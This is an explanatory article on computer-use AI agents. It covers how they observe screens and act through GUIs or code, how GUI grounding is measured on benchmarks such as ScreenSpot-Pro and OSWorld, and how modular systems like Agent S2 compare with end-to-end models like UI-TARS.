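# Computer-use agents and general AI: what perception, reasoning and planning at a screen do and do not show

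## What a computer-use agent is and how it operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's software. A person describes the task in words, for example "change the March rent in my budget to 1,250 and save the sheet as a PDF". The agent then uses the spreadsheet program much as an office worker would, looking at the screen, clicking on a cell, typing a number and opening a menu. Most agents act through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, icons and menus people use to operate software. Researchers and companies often describe these agents as combining perception, reasoning and planning, and some regard them as a step towards general AI.

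Many writers use "GUI agent" and "computer-use agent" to mean the same thing. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a GUI agent more narrowly, as a computer-use agent that perceives and acts mainly through graphical interfaces. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, also objects to the industry habit of equating the two. The broader term is more useful, since an agent can also change a spreadsheet without clicking on anything.

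### From scripts to general-purpose products

Software that operates other software is older than language models. Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, give the examples of Selenium, which controls web browsers, and AppleScript, which controls programs on Apple computers. Both replay a workflow that a programmer wrote in advance, using fixed references to elements of the interface. Such a script can change the March rent in a spreadsheet as long as the figure stays in the cell the programmer expected. If someone inserts a row above it, the script overwrites the wrong number.

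Agents that reinterpret the screen at each step became available to developers in the autumn of 2024. On 22 October, Anthropic opened a public beta in which its model Claude could look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Anthropic described the feature as experimental and error-prone. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing product powered by its Computer-Using Agent model, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

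In early 2026, Feng and Chen listed agents that work inside browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet) and inside a phone's operating system (the Doubao AI Phone). In late 2026, computer use is an ordinary tool of the leading general models. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's current developer guide covers GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models.

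### One cycle of the loop

All these products repeat the same loop of observing, deciding and acting. The 2026 survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* credits an earlier method, ReAct, with giving the loop its standard form, and treats the loop as what separates an agent from a chatbot.

Suppose the budget is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and cell B4 contains the March rent, 1,150. The user's sentence is the goal, and the first observation is a screenshot. The model uses both to work out which figure has to change, then returns an action, a left click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 305 from the top. Software around the model performs the click and takes another screenshot. The new screenshot shows a border around B4, and the next cycle begins. The whole task might run as follows.

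| Cycle | Observation | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sheet is open, with 1,150 beside "March rent" | Select the cell that holds the figure | Click on B4 |
| 2 | A border surrounds B4 | Replace the figure | Type 1,250 and press Enter |
| 3 | B4 shows 1,250 | The edit is in place, so the PDF comes next | Open the File menu |
| 4 | The menu lists an export command | Export the sheet | Click on the PDF option |
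| 5 | A window asks for a file name | Name the file | Type "budget" and press Enter |
| 6 | The sheet is back, with no error message | Make sure that the file exists | Open the folder |
| 7 | The folder contains budget.pdf | The task is complete | Stop and report to the user |

Bai and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

aₜ ∼ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the goal, oₜ is the observation at step t, mₜ is whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ is the action it takes next. π is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a computer-use agent, the policy is in practice the model. The sign ∼ means that the action is sampled from those probabilities, so the same agent facing the same screen may act differently on another run. Memory helps even in this small task. At cycle 3 the screen shows 1,250 in B4, and the agent can tell only from mₜ whether it has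 just changed that figure or the figure was there all along.

### Why the agent sees only part of the computer

A screenshot shows only a small part of a computer's state, which includes every file, window, setting and running program. In the budget example, the screenshot doesn't show the rows below the edge of the window, a second sheet whose formulas depend on B4, an older budget.pdf that the export would overwrite, or a minimised mail window with an unsent message quoting the old rent.

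*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in a running operating system, models computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model has sets of states, observations and actions, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that scores the outcome. "Partially observable" means the agent must choose its action from the observation, without access to the state itself.

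An agent can do damage when it misjudges the state of the device. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on phones, where the screen is small and much of the device's state stays out of view. One agent, told to delete all the events on "this Saturday", got the phone's date wrong and deleted Saturday events across several weeks.

An agent can miss things that happen between two screenshots. When Anthropic launched computer use in 2024, it compared Claude's view to a flipbook in *Developing a computer use model* and warned that the model could miss short-lived notifications. The screen can also change while the model is still computing. Chen and Wang (2026) illustrate this in *One Step, Four Clocks* with a balloon drifting across the screen. The agent picked the right point for the screenshot it had, but the click landed 84 pixels off the balloon. The Markov model above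 doesn't cover this case because its state changes only when the agent acts. In the budget task, an update notice could open over the sheet and receive the click meant for B4.

Memory provides some of the information missing from the current screen, but a complete record of a long task soon becomes expensive. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process text and images. Many systems therefore keep only recent screenshots or a written summary. If the summary omits a detail, the agent has to go back and look for it.

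### What the agent receives and what it can do

Screenshots are the most general kind of observation because they work for any program that draws on the screen. They preserve layout and colour, but the model has to identify every label and button from pixels.

An accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen, which operating systems and browsers maintain for aids such as screen readers for blind users. Web pages also have a document object model (DOM), a nested description of everything on the page. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the agent receives text from such a source, and a line may give an element's type, label and reference, as in "button, Search, ref_4". The agent can then click on ref_4 without finding the button in a picture, and the reference still works if the layout shifts.

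Structured observations also have gaps. A web-based spreadsheet that draws its cells as a single image may have no entry for cell B4, so the agent must rely on the screenshot. Tian and colleagues note that many phone apps supply incomplete or misleading trees. Structured observations can also be very long, and Bai and colleagues cite raw page structures of up to 800,000 tokens. Some agents combine the two sources, using the tree for names and the screenshot for layout.

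A computer-use agent's basic actions are those of a person with a mouse and keyboard: move, click, drag, scroll, type and press a key combination. Xie and colleagues add WAIT to let time pass, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. Anthropic's current tool has 17 actions, a few of which only gather information. One of these is zoom, which captures a region of the screen again at full resolution so that the model can read small text. What the model sees therefore depends partly on where it decides to zoom.

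The model may also return several actions at once. In the budget example, Anthropic's tool would let Claude click B4, type 1,250 and request a new screenshot in one response. This saves time, but the model gets no screenshot between the click and the typing, so if the click selects B5 by mistake, the new rent goes into B5. Anthropic's documentation recommends finer mouse control for selecting individual cells and warns that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

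An agent acts programmatically when it uses a command line, a script, a file edit or an API (a channel through which programs exchange requests directly) instead of the visible interface. A few lines of Python could change cell B4 in the file, and one LibreOffice command could convert the file to a PDF. Code can also operate the visible interface. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write and run scripts, with its click-and-type tool as an alternative, and some of those scripts use PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys.

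### The harness

A model by itself takes in text and images and produces text, with no connection to a mouse. The harness is the software around the model that supplies screenshots, executes actions and sets limits. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of its developer guide, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The harness usually runs the agent inside a virtual machine or another isolated environment, so that a wrong click cannot damage the user's own files.

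Choices in the harness, such as the limit on steps, affect how capable the agent appears. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds, OpenAI's stops after 20, and Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps. The seven-cycle budget task fits within all of these limits, but the same task with twelve months of rent to correct might not if the agent makes one change at a time. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet more steps, its score on OSWorld rose from 14.9% to 22.0%.

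Scaling has a similar effect. A harness often shrinks the screenshot before sending it, and the model gives click coordinates for the smaller image. If the harness has halved the image's width and height, a click at (206, 152) belongs at (412, 304) on the real screen. If a developer forgets this conversion, the agent will consistently miss its targets in the same direction, and the developer may wrongly blame the model's perception. Results on computer-use tasks therefore always depend on both the model and its harness.

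The harness can also hold back a risky action until the user approves it, and check the outcome at the end. OpenAI advises developers to inspect the actual result instead of relying on the model's final answer. For the budget, that means opening the PDF and looking for 1,250.

### Perception, reasoning and planning

The budget task requires perception, reasoning and planning. Perception is working out what the screen shows and what state the software is in, for example that the 1,150 beside "March rent" is the relevant figure and that no dialog is covering it. GUI grounding, one part of perception, turns a description such as "cell B4" into a location on the screen. Reasoning is drawing conclusions about what is true and what an action would do, for example that changing B4 will also change the yearly total. Planning is choosing and ordering subgoals, here editing before exporting, and revising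 them if a budget.pdf already exists.

Some companies and researchers divide the work differently. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) lists perception, reasoning and action. It has no separate heading for planning, but it says the model can "break tasks into multi-step plans" and includes thinking through the next steps under reasoning. *Agents' Last Exam* uses five layers (Brain, Eyes, Body, Hands and Feet) and puts both reasoning and planning in the Brain.

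The division into perception, reasoning and planning also serves four purposes, and evidence that supports it for one may not support it for another.

The most modest use of "perception, reasoning and planning" is as a list of functions that any agent has to perform somehow. The main risk is incompleteness, since the list omits memory and verification, which Bai and colleagues include among the stages of the loop.

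Engineers can use the division as a design. One model, the planner, may decide the next action in words while another, the grounder, finds the place to click. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for advanced workflows, with a stronger reasoning model planning and a second model clicking. Other systems use one model for everything. Both designs can perform the same functions, so a reader can't tell how an agent is built from a list of its functions.

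The division can also help diagnose failures by assigning each one to an ability. Xie and colleagues attributed the failures of the agents they tested in 2024 mainly to GUI grounding and to weak operational knowledge, or knowledge of how particular programs work, which has no obvious place among the three abilities. Some errors fit more than one ability. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. Suppose the budget sheet is locked, the typing has no effect, and the agent exports a PDF with the old rent. An engineer could call this a perception failure because the agent didn't look at the screen, a reasoning failure because it made a false inference, or a planning failure because its plan lacked a checking step.

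The most ambitious claim about computer-use agents is that an agent that perceives, reasons and plans well enough to run a computer has abilities that reach well beyond computers, or is on the way to acquiring them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such agents "a concrete route toward more general computer-use intelligence". That is narrower than general AI, since an agent could become competent with every program on a computer and still be limited to computers.

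## GUI grounding: finding the right place on the screen

GUI grounding is the step from a phrase such as "cell B4" to a location on the screen. It is simple to test. The model receives a screenshot and a phrase and returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside a rectangle marking the target. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) described grounding as the key challenge for agents that work from screenshots alone. They trained an early model for it, also called SeeClick, and built ScreenSpot, a test that researchers still use.

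### What counts as a correct click

Cheng and colleagues write the task as

p(y | s, x)

where s is the screenshot, x is the description of an element and y is the element's location. The model estimates how probable each location is, given the screenshot and the description, and returns one answer. The usual score is click accuracy: the number of test items in which the returned point lies inside the box, divided by the total number of items.

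Suppose the box around B4 runs from 380 to 460 pixels across and from 296 to 314 pixels down the screen. The click at (412, 305) in the budget task is correct. A click at (412, 316) lands in B5 and scores zero, the same as a click in the far corner of the screen. A click at (459, 297) is just inside the corner of the cell and earns full marks. Some models return a box instead of a point, and *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) then takes the centre of that box as the click.

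### Reading text, recognising icons and noticing state

Perception also includes reading text, recognising what an icon does and working out what state a program is in. An agent can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. A model may read the figure 1,150 correctly but locate it 40 pixels too low. It may find "the picture of a printer" without identifying what the button does. Cell B4 is in the same place whether or not the sheet is locked, so a correct click is no evidence that the model detected the lock.

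In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested understanding and grounding separately. The understanding test gave the model a screenshot, a question and four to six possible answers, and never required it to give a location. They concluded that the general models of 2025 were strong at high-level planning and reasoning but far weaker at precise visual interaction.

In practice, a grounding test can also require other abilities, depending on how its instructions are worded. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes a test, UI-Vision, with basic, functional and spatial instructions. For a printer icon, these might be "the Print button", "the button that puts the sheet on paper" and "the icon to the right of Save". The model has to know what the icon does to follow the functional instruction, and has to find Save first to follow the spatial one.

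### Writing coordinates as text

SeeClick generates screen positions as digits, in the same way as any other text. Given a phone screenshot and a question about where to click to see a musician's new album, it writes "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. Some earlier systems had added 1,000 special tokens to the model's vocabulary to represent positions, but Cheng and colleagues showed that ordinary digits were enough.

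Cheng and colleagues put most of their work into the training data. They collected about 300,000 web pages and used each page's code to find elements that had visible text or a description that appears when the mouse hovers over them. The code supplied each element's wording and location, so nobody had to label the elements by hand. Adding phone screens and general image data brought the total to about a million examples, which they used to train Qwen-VL, a general model that accepts text and images.

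ScreenSpot, the test introduced with SeeClick, has more than 600 screenshots and 1,272 instructions from phones, desktop computers and websites. Annotators chose commonly used apps and drew a box around each target. SeeClick scored 53.4%, against 5.2% for the unmodified Qwen-VL and 16.2% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time. Text was easier to find than icons. On desktop screens, SeeClick found 72.2% of text targets but only 30.0% of icons and other controls without text.

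Better grounding also helped with whole tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-VL and SeeClick on the same 2,800 demonstrations of simple web tasks. Across 35 kinds of task, Qwen-VL scored 48.4% and SeeClick scored 67.0%. Poor grounding evidently limited Qwen-VL, at least on simplified pages where it was fairly easy to decide what to do.

Two later models, UGround and OS-Atlas, also output coordinates as text but learned from different data. UGround used about 10 million training examples and accepted larger images. OS-Atlas added many more screens from desktop operating systems. Its developers also corrected labelling errors in ScreenSpot and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2.

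The standard method for training a model to write coordinates as text penalises it for giving a low probability to a single stored answer. If that answer is the centre of a wide button, the method penalises the model for choosing a point near the button's left edge, although a click there would work equally well.

### Small targets on large displays

ScreenSpot made grounding look easier than it is on the screens many office workers use. Li and colleagues point out that many of its images are cropped pieces of a screen, which makes the target look large. Its targets cover 2.01% of the image on average. For ScreenSpot-Pro, they asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to capture full screens during their normal work, draw a box around the target and write the instruction. At least two annotators reviewed each item. The test has 1,581 instructions from 23 applications,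 including AutoCAD, Photoshop, MATLAB and Excel, across three operating systems. Its targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average, and its largest screenshots are 5120 × 2880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026).

A toolbar icon 24 pixels wide and 24 pixels high on a 3840 × 2160 display covers 576 of 8,294,400 pixels, or about 0.007% of the screen. That is a tenth of the average for targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. Many models cannot accept a screenshot that large, so software shrinks it first. UGround took images of up to 1344 × 1344 pixels, and Qwen-VL took 448 × 448. The table shows how shrinking affects the icon if the screenshot keeps its proportions.

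| Image given to the model | Size of the icon in that image | Share of the image | Error on the real screen from a one-pixel mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen, 3840 × 2160 | 24 × 24 pixels | 0.007% | 1 pixel |
| Full screen shrunk to 1344 × 756 | 8.4 × 8.4 pixels | 0.007% | 2.9 pixels |
| Full screen shrunk to 448 × 252 | 2.8 × 2.8 pixels | 0.007% | 8.6 pixels |
| A 1024 × 1024 crop, not shrunk | 24 × 24 pixels | 0.055% | 1 pixel |

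Shrinking leaves the icon's share of the image unchanged but removes its detail. At 448 pixels wide, the icon is only about three pixels across, and a printer may look the same as a disk. The model also has to be more precise, because the icon's edge is 12 pixels from its centre on the real screen but 1.4 pixels in the shrunken image. An error of two pixels in the shrunken image is therefore a miss. Rounding can cause misses too. If a model writes coordinates to two decimal places, the positions it can specify on this display are 38.4 pixels apart horizontally, and a 24-pixel icon can fall entirely between two of them.

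The first results on ScreenSpot-Pro were poor. OS-Atlas-7B had the highest score, 18.9%. UGround scored 16.5%, SeeClick 1.1%, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model, 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of text targets but only 4.0% of icons. Li and colleagues suggest that resolution only partly explains the difficulty with icons. Designers of professional programs expect users to know the symbols already, and those symbols rarely appear in the web data on which many models train.

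### Zooming in

Cropping restores the detail that shrinking removes, as the last row of the table shows, but the model has to know where to crop. ReGround, the simplest method that Li and colleagues tried, crops the region around the model's first guess and runs the model again on that crop. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 40.2% with crops of 1024 × 1024 pixels, but only to 25.1% with crops of 512 × 512 pixels. Li and colleagues attributed the lower score to lost context. For example, a close-up of a Save icon doesn't show which of two open windows it belongs to.

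ReGround also fails when the first guess is far from the target. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instruction was to delete a file or folder, but the first guess fell on a code editor in the background, so the crop excluded the file window containing the right button. Their more elaborate method, ScreenSeekeR, uses GPT-4o to suggest regions to search. GPT-4o can draw on common layouts, such as a "new" button usually being near a "delete" button. OS-Atlas-7B then looks for the target in those regions, and GPT-4o checks the result. This combination scored 48.1%.

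GPT-4o alone had scored 0.8% on the same test. It could judge roughly where a control was likely to be, and could often recognise the right one in a crop, but it almost never gave accurate coordinates. This is good evidence that a model can know about interfaces without being able to locate things in them, and many larger agents therefore use a separate grounder.

Some of the difficulty with icons also came from how models viewed them. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents SPARK, a method that guides which parts of the screen a model examines closely. SPARK raised the score of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, from 14.1% to 40.6% on icons in engineering design software and from 35.8% to 67.9% on icons in office software. The underlying model was the same with and without SPARK, so it must already have had much of the knowledge needed to recognise those icons.

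Zooming can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *GroundCascade*, Phoulady and Phoulady (2026) measured this with Indeed-UI-32B, a recent grounding model. Having the model look again at a crop of the screenshot raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 73.69% to 82.67%. The second look corrected 184 errors but made 42 correct answers wrong.

The paper's own system, GroundCascade, compares the point predicted from the full screen with the point predicted from the crop. If they differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, it accepts the answer. Otherwise it uses a second model, and if the disagreement persists, it makes a final prediction from a new crop containing all the candidate points. This raised the score to 85.33%. The two points agreed on 1,191 of the 1,581 items, and the accepted answer was still wrong in 9.8% of those cases. Agreement makes an answer more likely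 to be right, but a model can choose the same wrong button twice.

### Numbered marks and image patches

A model can also select an element without giving coordinates. In a method called Set-of-Mark, software finds the elements on the screen, often from the accessibility tree, and draws a numbered box around each one. If the model answers "14", the harness clicks in the middle of box 14. Xie and colleagues tested this as one of the inputs in *OSWorld*. Choosing a number is much easier than giving coordinates for a model that reads the screen well but is bad at locating elements. But the model cannot choose an element that the software failed to mark, such as a spreadsheet cell missing from the tree. On a crowded professional screen, the marks may also cover the icons they label.

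GUI-Actor, a system from 2025, points to parts of the image directly. Models of this kind cut a screenshot into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, a vector. GUI-Actor adds one special token to the model's output, whose vector stands for the place to act. It then compares that vector, q, with the vector kᵢ of each patch. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on patch i is

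aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The dot product q · kᵢ is large when patch i matches the place to act, and dividing by the sum over all patches makes the weights add up to 1. This is attention, the same operation that language models use to relate words. The patches with the highest weights form candidate regions, and a separate verifier picks the most plausible one. Training can treat every patch that overlaps the target as correct, so the model isn't penalised for choosing a good point away from the centre. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-TARS-72B, which is about ten times larger and writes coordinates, scored 38.1%.

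A patch can be larger than a small icon, especially after the screenshot is shrunk. *Seg2Click* (2026) instead predicts a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the target. With both built on the same 3-billion-parameter model, Seg2Click scored 47.0% and GUI-Actor 42.2%. Larger models helped most with the smallest targets. Increasing the size of Seg2Click's model from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters raised accuracy by 13.9 points on targets covering at most 0.01% of the screen, which would include the 24-pixel icon, and by 4.6 points on targets covering more than 0.1%.

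### Rewarding clicks that land in the box

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcome of its answers, so the training signal can match the test exactly. In the simplest version, the model gives several answers for the same screenshot and phrase. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if the point is anywhere inside the target's box, whether near the edge or at the centre, and 0 if it is outside. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. If three of eight attempts hit the target, the average reward is 0.375, so each hit is 0.625 above the average and each miss is 0.375 below it.

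When the target is a tiny icon, all eight attempts may miss. Every reward is then zero, so no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the example. Starting with a model that already hits some targets therefore helps. *GroundGUI* (2026) first trains a model on stored answers, then applies reinforcement learning to 12,000 further examples.

Reinforcement learning has needed little data. *GUI-C²* (2026) reports 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,624 examples. An earlier system, GUI-G1, used 17,000 and scored lower. The model in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) learned through the same kind of training to zoom in over several steps, and it reached 52.8% with 18,500 examples. These systems started from models already trained on large collections of images and text, so the example counts cover only the last stage of training.

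Some researchers also apply reinforcement learning without correct answers. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* adapts a model to each benchmark using all of the benchmark's screenshots and instructions, but not the correct boxes. The resulting score shows how well the model can adjust to a known set of screens, so it doesn't show how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

### Scores in late 2026

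Good models now differ only slightly on the original ScreenSpot tests. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 76.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the same model. In *GroundingPI* (2026), a smaller model reaches 97.5% on web icons in ScreenSpot-v2 but 65.8% overall on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model's developers warn that near-perfect results on the easier test don't mean grounding is solved.

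Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro are now close to the test's ceiling. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7%. *MHVF* (2026) collects results for methods that crop and search, the best of which is GUI-Lens, which applies successive crops with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores below show how much results have changed since Li and colleagues released the test in January 2025.

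| Model or system | How it looks at the screen | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full screenshot | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Full screenshot | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | Guided search (ScreenSeekeR) | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with further training | Learned zooming | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No tools | 76.9% | OpenAI |
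| Indeed-UI models | Crops and a second model | 85.3% | Phoulady and Phoulady |
| Claude Fable 5 | No tools | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Successive crops (GUI-Lens) | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-6 Astra | No tools | 92.7% | OpenAI |

The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. The rows also mix different test setups. GPT-5.5 with cropping scored 11 points higher than the later GPT-5.6 Sol without tools, so a fair comparison needs the same setup for each model. Phoulady and Phoulady's system led the official ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard in November 2026, ahead of an entry at 82.73%. Their paper lists Astra's higher score separately, among proprietary general-purpose models.

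In early 2025, a general model such as GPT-4o needed a specialist system to locate targets on the screen. By late 2026, a general model with no tools scored higher than the specialist systems. At 92.7%, Astra still missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and an agent has to make many clicks in a single task.

### What a high score leaves open

In every ScreenSpot-Pro item, the phrase already identifies the target. The user in the budget task asked for a change to the March rent and a PDF, but never mentioned B4, the File menu or the export command. Someone or something had to work out that those were the right things to click, and in what order. A grounding test doesn't measure that ability, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to choose what to click next.

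The target is also always on the screen, because Li and colleagues checked that each instruction matched exactly one element. A model therefore loses nothing by always returning a point. An agent at work may look for a Save button that a dialog has covered, and it should then report that the button isn't visible. OSWorld-G, another grounding test, has 54 such cases among its 564 items. Phoulady and Phoulady left them out and reported 88.43% on the remaining 510, so their score measures only how well a system finds targets that are present.

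Scores also depend on the software and the wording. SPARK's best result on ScreenSpot-Pro was 75.9%, but it scored 44.7% on UI-Vision, which uses functional and spatial phrases. The two tests use different screens, so wording may explain only part of the gap. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of language by translating the ScreenSpot-Pro instructions into Chinese while keeping the screenshots the same. UGround's score fell from about 16% to 7.7% because the phrases were harder to connect to the icons.

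A grounding item asks for one point on a still image. The model doesn't have to choose between a single and a double click, drag a corner to the right place, or check whether the click did anything. Click errors still matter in longer work, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) lists them among the ways current agents fail. But *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that, among the genuine failures, planning errors and failures to check results outweighed grounding and execution errors.

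## Reasoning and planning, in separate modules or in one model

An agent that can find any button still has to decide which one to press, and that takes reasoning and planning. Reasoning produces conclusions that are true or false whatever the agent does next, such as "changing the rent in B4 will change the yearly total". Planning produces an order of steps, such as "edit first, then export". This order is neither true nor false, but it is better than the reverse because exporting first would produce a PDF with the old rent.

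Researchers often use one name for both reasoning and planning. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists five patterns of System 2 reasoning, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought: breaking a task into subtasks, keeping to the original goal, recognising milestones, trying things out, and reflecting on mistakes. The first is plainly planning, and most of the others mix planning with reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* uses a similar phrase, but only for observable behaviour such as explicit plans, checks and backtracking. It treats the phrase as an analogy, not as evidence that agents reason as people do.

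### Three hard cases

Suppose the PDF command in the File menu is greyed out because the agent has typed 1,250 into cell B4 but hasn't pressed Enter. A competent agent notices the grey text, concludes that the command is unavailable, traces this to the unfinished edit and presses Enter before trying again. Another agent clicks the grey command and waits for a file window that never opens. The click alone doesn't show why the agent failed. It may have missed the difference in shade, noticed the shade without knowing what it meant, or known that the command was unavailable but had no better idea. Recognizing from the grey text that a command is unavailable requires knowing the convention, so perception already uses some of the knowledge that reasoning draws on.

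An engineer could show the model the same screenshot and ask whether the PDF command is available. A wrong answer would point to a perception error or missing knowledge. A right answer would be less conclusive, because the question directs the model to the state of that command, which the original task did not.

An unexpected dialog may require the agent to change its plan. If an update notice covers the sheet, the agent can click "Later" and continue as planned. If the dialog warns that budget.pdf already exists and offers to replace it, the agent has to work out whether the user still needs the old file, and perhaps choose a new name. If the dialog asks for a password, the agent should probably stop. UI-TARS has an action for this, CallUser, which hands control back to the user. All three dialogs may be equally easy to read, but the agent has to understand what each one means for the task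 before it can tell whether its plan needs to change.

In the hardest case, a step succeeds but its result shows that the plan was wrong. The agent types 1,250 into B4 and the cell shows 1,250, but the yearly total at the bottom of the sheet doesn't change. The total evidently comes from elsewhere, perhaps a second sheet where the user really keeps the rents. An agent that checks only whether B4 holds the right number will miss this. To catch the problem, it has to predict how the total should change, check the total, and abandon its plan when the two don't match. If it exports the PDF anyway, the record of clicks and screenshots won't show which of these abilities failed, just as with the locked sheet.

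*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case from a real test. The user asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" in the settings. The agent found no option with exactly that name, revised its plan and found the right setting. It had to read the labels, infer that another label might mean the same thing, and change its plan. The sequence of actions doesn't show where one ability stopped and the next began.

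### Agent S2: a manager, a worker and three grounding experts

A modular design gives some of these functions to separate programs, so an engineer can read what passes between them. Agent S2 has a manager that breaks the task into subgoals, a worker that chooses individual actions, and three grounding experts that find where each action should happen. In the published tests, the manager and worker were general models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

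| Part | What it receives | What it returns | Example from the budget task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The user's instruction, the current screenshot and the earlier subgoals | An ordered list of remaining subgoals | "Change the March rent", then "Export the sheet as a PDF" |
| Worker | The first subgoal and the latest screenshot | One action, with a description of its target | Click on "the File menu at the top left" |
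| Visual expert | A screenshot and a description | One point on the screen | A point inside the word "File" |
| Textual expert | A screenshot and the first and last words of a passage | The positions where the passage starts and ends | The two ends of a note below the table |
| Structural expert | Cell names and values | Updated cells | B4: 1,250 |

The worker chooses an expert for each action. The visual expert is UI-TARS-72B, a model that can also operate a computer alone. The textual expert is Tesseract, an older program for reading printed characters, which is better at finding the exact edge of a word. The structural expert writes values into a spreadsheet through code, without clicking. If one expert fails, the worker can try another. In one recorded run, it tried to select a paragraph with the visual expert, detected the failure and switched to the textual expert.

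The worker ends each subgoal by reporting success or failure, and the manager then rewrites the remaining subgoals. Agashe and colleagues call this proactive planning. A reactive manager would revise its list only after a failure, so it would miss the third hard case above. When the worker reports that B4 now holds 1,250, a reactive manager moves on to the export, while a proactive one first checks the new screenshot and may detect that the total hasn't changed.

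In Agent S2, the manager makes decisions about the whole task, the worker makes decisions about the next action, and neither does the pointing. This division doesn't match the one into perception, reasoning and planning, because the manager and the worker both look at screenshots and reason about them.

On OSWorld, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 27.0% of tasks within 15 steps and 34.5% within 50, both the best published results in the comparison at the time. It also scored 29.8% on a set of Windows tasks, against 19.5% for the previous best system, and 54.3% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. The manager did not contribute to the phone result, because Agashe and colleagues ran the worker without it on those shorter tasks.

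They measured what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time on a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks. Proactive planning raised the success rate over reactive planning by 4.62 points at 15 steps and 6.15 points at 50, which amounts to three and four extra successes. Using all three grounding experts together added two successes at 15 steps and three at 50. Both features helped at both step limits, but a rerun could easily shift numbers this small.

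### UI-TARS: one model trained on recorded work

An end-to-end model takes screenshots as input and outputs actions, with no separate grounder. Qin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built UI-TARS this way because they thought modular systems depended too heavily on their designers. Any change to an application could force someone to rewrite a prompt or rule. New experience seldom changed the underlying models, and a fault in one module could disrupt the rest.

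At step n, UI-TARS writes a short thought tₙ and then an action aₙ. Qin and colleagues express this as a probability, which can be shortened to

P(tₙ, aₙ | g, h, oₙ)

where g is the instruction, oₙ is the current screenshot, and h is the history. The history keeps every earlier thought and action but only a few recent screenshots (the limit was five in the experiments). The thoughts therefore also serve as memory. If the agent wrote "the rent was 1,150 before I changed it", that figure remains available after the screenshot has gone.

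Training such a model takes complete records of people at work, which are scarce. Most recorded trajectories contain screenshots and clicks but no reasons, so Qin and colleagues added the reasons afterwards. They first showed a vision-language model each recorded step, including the correct action, and prompted it to write the thought that might have led to that action. They warned that such a thought can match the action without explaining it. For example, a model that has been shown that the next click is on File can write "I should open the File menu" without working out why that is the right step.

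To fix this, the researchers had an early version of UI-TARS produce several pairs of thought and action for each step without seeing the recorded action, and they kept a thought only if it led to that action. This is a better filter, though a mistaken thought can still lead to the right click. The final dataset also included about 6 million illustrated software tutorials, which supplied general knowledge of how programs work.

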